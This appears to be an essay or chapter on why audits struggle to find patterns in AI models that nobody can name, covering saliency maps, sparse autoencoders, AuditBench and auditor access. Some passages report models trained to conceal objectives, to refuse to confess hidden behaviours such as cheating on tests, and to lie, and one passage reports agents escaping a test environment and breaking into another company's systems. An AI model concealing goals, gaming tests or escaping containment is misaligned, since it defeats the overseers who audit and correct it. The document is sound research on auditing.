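Model B's failure at the second hospital suggests a general limit of audits. An audit checks a model for things the auditor can specify, such as reliance on a patient's race or a tendency to flatter users. Models also rely on regularities that nobody can specify in advance, so a model can pass an audit while relying on one of them.

Both premises depend on what it takes to specify a pattern. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a concept unknown if researchers could not have said beforehand that it was the answer to their question, even if they fully understand it once they see it. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is unknown in this sense to an auditor who has not thought of tags. A sum of 10,000 faint cues may be unknown in a stronger sense, because there may be no short description of it even after someone has found it. A tool that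 lists candidate patterns could reveal the tag but be useless for the sum. Auditors can also sometimes measure a pattern's effect without identifying the pattern, so they are not quite limited to checking what they can specify.

### Reading and filtering the training data

Reading the training data works best when individual examples look odd, such as a scan with writing on it. It works less well when every example looks normal and a feature is just more common in one class than in another. Suppose a small mark appears on 60% of scans from ill patients and 40% of scans from healthy ones. No single scan looks wrong, so an auditor will find the pattern only if they think to count the marks.

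A language model can read more examples than a person, but it also misses patterns. For *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) wrote 200 cover letters for a security job and planted known differences in them, such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school. When GPT-5.4 read all the letters, or samples of them, and listed the features that distinguished them, it missed some of the planted differences and merged others.

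Their own method shows a language model two letters at a time and asks how they differ. A statistical model then combines the answers. If Δ is the difference between two letters on some feature, the probability that the language model mentions the feature is

σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, and γ reflects how readily the language model mentions that feature. If γ is −2, the probability is 21% for letters that are equal on the feature and 73% for letters that differ by 3. Not mentioning a feature is therefore evidence too. This method recovered all the planted features.

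The method is an improvement for finding patterns that people could describe but have overlooked. It cannot find a pattern that has no description, because it works from written descriptions of each difference. The team also chose the planted features by name, so these were all patterns that people could describe.

Filters have the same weakness, since someone has to specify what to remove. In the owl experiments, the trait survived filtering because no single list of numbers contained anything objectionable. Deleting lists at random would not help much either, because if the evidence is spread evenly over 10,000 lists, deleting 5,000 leaves half of it.

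Auditors can also trace a model's prediction back to its training data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected that prediction. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites work that used them to find mislabeled examples. It also cites a robot-learning study that identified harmful demonstrations and then got the best results to date with only 33% of the original training data. But an auditor first has to choose a prediction to trace, which is hard without some suspicion of what is wrong.

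### Explanation maps and unsuspected cues

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" the systems' output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act does not define how accurate an interpretation must be, so a developer could meet the requirement with a map of the pixels that most affected an answer.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such maps reveal a cue the user does not already suspect. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", stripes or a blurred background.

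To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the team added it to images that lacked it and that the network had put in other classes. They then counted how often the network switched to the class that had carried the cue in training. They called a network defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three cues.

The team then compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows results for four ways of drawing maps of hand X-rays, with the tag as the cue.

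| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag in networks that use it (first row), which helps an auditor who already suspects the tag. But they also highlight it in networks that ignore it (second row), so an auditor who trusted the maps would raise false alarms.

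The third row represents an auditor who has no tagged images and doesn't know to look for any. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but an auditor usually has just one network and cannot know what a normal network's map would have looked like. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the team knew what to look for.

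Another method, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them, but not the blur. When the team supplied only ordinary medical concepts, the results for defective and normal networks did not differ significantly.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings for defective networks:

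| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but normal networks also got medians of 3 or 4, so a 3 is weak evidence of rejection. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test clearly rejected the defective network.

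*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues. Like Adebayo's team, it compares explanations from models with and without the cue. This is a fair way to measure how much information an explanation contains, but an auditor with only one model cannot make the comparison.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features

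A sparse autoencoder does not need a suspicion to start from. Researchers run a model on many texts or images and record its representation x at one layer, a list of D numbers. The autoencoder then describes each x using M features, where M is usually much larger than D. It calculates a score for every feature, keeps the K highest and sets the rest to zero:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

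It then rebuilds the representation from the few features that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the tables W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b to lower the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖². Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the model's representation.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can keep only the feature with the highest score. For simplicity, each score is the dot product of the feature's direction and the representation. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the autoencoder keeps the third feature and rebuilds x exactly as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8). Researchers use this tool on networks with superposition because it can find more features than the space has perpendicular directions, in this case three features in a space with two.

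The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and others on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. In a separate prompt, they then ask a language model to mark which new texts fit the label. The label scores well if these marks agree with the feature's activity.

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in two large evaluations from 2025. In one, which covered 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers trained on the autoencoders' features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own representations. Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks start with a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They argue that sparse autoencoders have an advantage because they produce a list from which researchers can pick out concepts they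 had not thought of.

Researchers studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, so the model had apparently planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by changing the features. Other researchers found features that distinguish one version of a model from another, including the correct use of archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would".

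Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature need not mislead anyone. Once researchers have a description of the feature, they can use it to label new data directly and check whether the concept predicts the outcome. This is a good safeguard, but it works only for features with a description.

### Whether the listed features are really there

An auditor who trains a second autoencoder on the same model may get a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared just 30% of them when they differed only in their random seed.

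In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

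The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, and much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

Taken together, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the representation in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, one can give directions in a town in blocks north and east or in blocks northeast and southeast, and both systems reach every address even though they share no direction. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm that a region of the representation matters even though no individual feature in it is reproducible.

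An auditor also has less reason than someone measuring prediction to dismiss a feature with low average importance. If a feature is active at one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 5 bits, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 bits. The feature still matters a great deal if it triggers harmful behavior.

Autoencoders tend to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial representations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

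The team then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels fit the features. One version kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. That still leaves room for learning, because such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting point. The results show that the usual tests are too easy, but they don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

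*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports newer measures that clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. But its benchmarks depend on concepts that people have already annotated, so they cannot show whether an unnamed feature is real.

Labels can also depend on the tool that produces them. Some tools, called lenses, are fitted to a collection of text and then used to translate a model's internal state into the word the model seems likely to produce. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one lens to English and one to Chinese, and applied both to the same internal states of a Ministral model. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words for every prompt, while two lenses fitted to the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. For up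 to 78% of prompts at one layer, the same underlying feature contributed most to both the English and the Chinese lens's top words. But an auditor who relied on the words could draw the wrong conclusion about which language the model was working in.

### New words for machine concepts

If human labels fit badly, people could coin new ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes this for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. It notes that researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive. A separate word such as "sentiment-M" would remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from ours.

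They also tried the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of answers, and another controlled their variety. A third stood for what the model treats as a good answer, so people could use it in prompts and study the model's answers.

One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe any new concept with existing ones, if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are clumsy and do not combine well. Someone who had to describe a house every time could hardly form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Another objection is that the difference between human and machine concepts will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the difference to grow once machines surpass people, because people by definition do not yet know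 how to do what those machines do.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. A new word would still help auditors compare findings and test for the same feature in other models. But someone first has to find the features and decide which of the many thousands to name.

Auditors might at least be able to tell that their vocabulary is missing a concept. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveler expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveler can't explain without the concept of depth.

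To detect such cases, the team compares two known concepts with an unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the unnamed feature. The three conflict when

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂)

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Greater depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. Parisini and colleagues calculate the similarities with more weight on directions that affect the model's prediction in uncertain cases. In 50 simulations of each world, the resulting score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two.

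The test can detect a missing concept that nobody has named, but only if that concept disrupts the relations among known ones. The simulated task was to determine whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. On the flat Earth, depth still affects the answer, but it is unrelated to the other two distances, so it produces no conflict. A low score therefore does not show that the list of concepts is complete.

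### Searching for planted traits

The most direct way to test auditors is to give them a model with a hidden trait that the testers already know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams, who were not told about the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute these successes to access to the model's weights and training data, and report that the team that failed could only send the model questions.

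Such contests need human experts, who cannot repeat the search once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The team trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and half on documents that describe it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

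The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, with or without an additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text from many varied openings | 58.0% |
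| Chat, plus the model's guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose first words the investigator chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

A second language model helped generate varied inputs for the three best tools. When the investigator used the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that examine the model's internals were less successful overall, though some helped with particular models.

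Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average. In one type of model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but several other tools reached 14 or 15. The investigator had more trouble forming the right hypothesis than finding evidence. In one case, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the hidden behavior, which was cheating on programming tests.

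### Whether nameable traits are a fair test

These trials show that auditors can find something without knowing beforehand what it is, which is good evidence that an audit can do more than check a prepared list. But every trait in AuditBench has a one-sentence description, and an investigator succeeds only by writing a sentence that matches it, so a pattern that can't be put into words could never count as found.

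The tools also favor patterns that make sense to a reader. The team's autoencoder tool discards places in a text where a language model judges that the active features share no theme, because these places are probably noise. This is a reasonable way to look for the 14 planted behaviors, but it could also discard a pattern for which people have no concept.

The training method also made a large difference. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained only on demonstrations of it. Traits may be harder to find the less explicitly the training data describes them, which would make it harder to audit for patterns that no text has ever described. However, the two groups also differed in how the team trained them not to confess, and all the traits were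 still easy to name.

Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its representations, while a trait that develops gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely. The tools might also rank differently with a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5.

Auditing success should carry over better when a hidden cause has a visible effect. Asking the student model about its favorite animal could reveal its preference for owls, even though nobody could see that preference in the lists of numbers. Model B's faint pattern has no such visible effect at the first hospital.

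### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from seeing more of a model, asking it more questions and using larger detectors. They trained detectors for three kinds of audit.

The detectors mainly needed more queries and computing power to estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups. Access to the classifiers' internals helped little, because the gap is a property of the classifiers' outputs.

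The second audit looked for developers who answer a query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. They did better when given the model's raw scores and internal layers.

In detecting lies told by four large language models, access to a single internal layer helped more than a large amount of extra data. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts.

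The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, it was close to 0.50 for two of the models. More data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to the lies in the training data.

This drop matters even more for unnamed patterns. All three audits used labeled examples of what the auditor was looking for, and nobody can collect labeled examples of an unknown pattern. With more access, auditors can look in more places, but they still have to know what would count as a finding.

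Outside auditors often have little access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that laws and guidelines assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. In each of the seven cases they examined most closely, that access was too limited to check every claim.

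### Removing information and measuring the change

An auditor doesn't need to know what a feature means to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. Gu and Last (2026) did this in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network, which represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points. They took features from an existing sparse autoencoder and shifted the weather in the input to other longitudes. Most features that track weather move with it, but some stayed at the same mesh points regardless of the weather there.

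These grid-locked features correspond to no known atmospheric quantity, but removing one of them raised the error of a two-day forecast by an average of 19% across six starting conditions. The forecast predicted the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was fixed to land made almost no difference. An auditor who considered only features with a physical meaning would have dismissed a feature that the forecasts depended on heavily.

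Many other grid-locked features had smaller effects, and Gu and Last do not know what the important one does. They suggest such features might carry information between regions, but a first test did not support this. It is also unclear whether a model that relies on such a feature is less trustworthy. The feature seems to be a product of the network's design, and Buckner's question about artifacts applies to it as well as to a lens flare.

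Features with familiar labels were not always reliable either. GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast tropical storms intensify. Gu and Last amplified a feature associated with rising moist air in forecasts of seven storms. When they picked the best amplification strength for each storm afterwards, the error in storm pressure fell by a median of 51%. But when they chose the strength for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, higher than the 6.4 of the unmodified forecast.

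Removing a feature can also make it seem less important or more important than it is. If a model has two copies of the same information, removing either one may change nothing, as with the nine squares of the chest X-rays. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical, because 20 features form 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three, and more than a million combinations in all. Removing a feature may also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to what the feature contained. In their storm experiments, Gu and Last checked for this by making random changes of the same size and by changing unrelated features that were active equally often.

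The details of such tests can change the conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how one small network worked. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues recommend also running every method on random models and checking whether results hold for several sets of inputs.

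Auditors can also remove information from the data and train a new network, as researchers did with the filtered chest X-rays. This shows whether the remaining information is enough for the task, but not what the original network relied on.

### Comparing models trained separately

Disagreement between models can reveal that they rely on different cues, even if nobody knows what the cues are. Models A and B disagree on 9.5% of scans at the first hospital but on half at the second. An auditor can see this increase without knowing the correct diagnoses, and can then ask doctors to examine the disputed scans.

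The comparison misses any weakness the models share. Two copies of model B would agree on every scan at the second hospital and both be wrong half the time. The work on underspecification showed that training with different random seeds may or may not produce models that use different cues, so agreement is weak evidence that a model is sound. Changing the network's design or the training data as well makes a shared weakness less likely but cannot exclude it.

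Cost is another obstacle. A hospital can afford to train 50 small networks, but an outside auditor cannot afford to train a second frontier language model. Comparing a model with its earlier version is cheaper. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Such a comparison can reveal what the latest training changed, but not a pattern that the earlier version already had.

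### Tracking where the data came from

Knowing which model generated the training data can help developers even when they cannot find a signal in it. A trait passes from teacher to student through number lists most easily when both start from the same model, so developers could use a record of which model wrote the lists to identify where the risk is greatest. They could then use a teacher from another model family, or test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output.

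The same applies to scans. If each image comes with a record of its hospital, machine and date, auditors can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the others and test on the one they left out. A large drop in accuracy means that the network relied on something that does not carry over to that hospital, even if nobody can identify it. Auditors can also check whether the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis, as it did to some extent for patients' outcomes in the arthritis study.

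Records can be wrong or incomplete, especially for text collected from the web, where AI-written passages are often unlabeled. Switching to a teacher from a different model family reduces the risk but does not remove it, because weak transfer can still occur. Testing on a hospital left out of training will not reveal that a network relies on a habit all the hospitals share.
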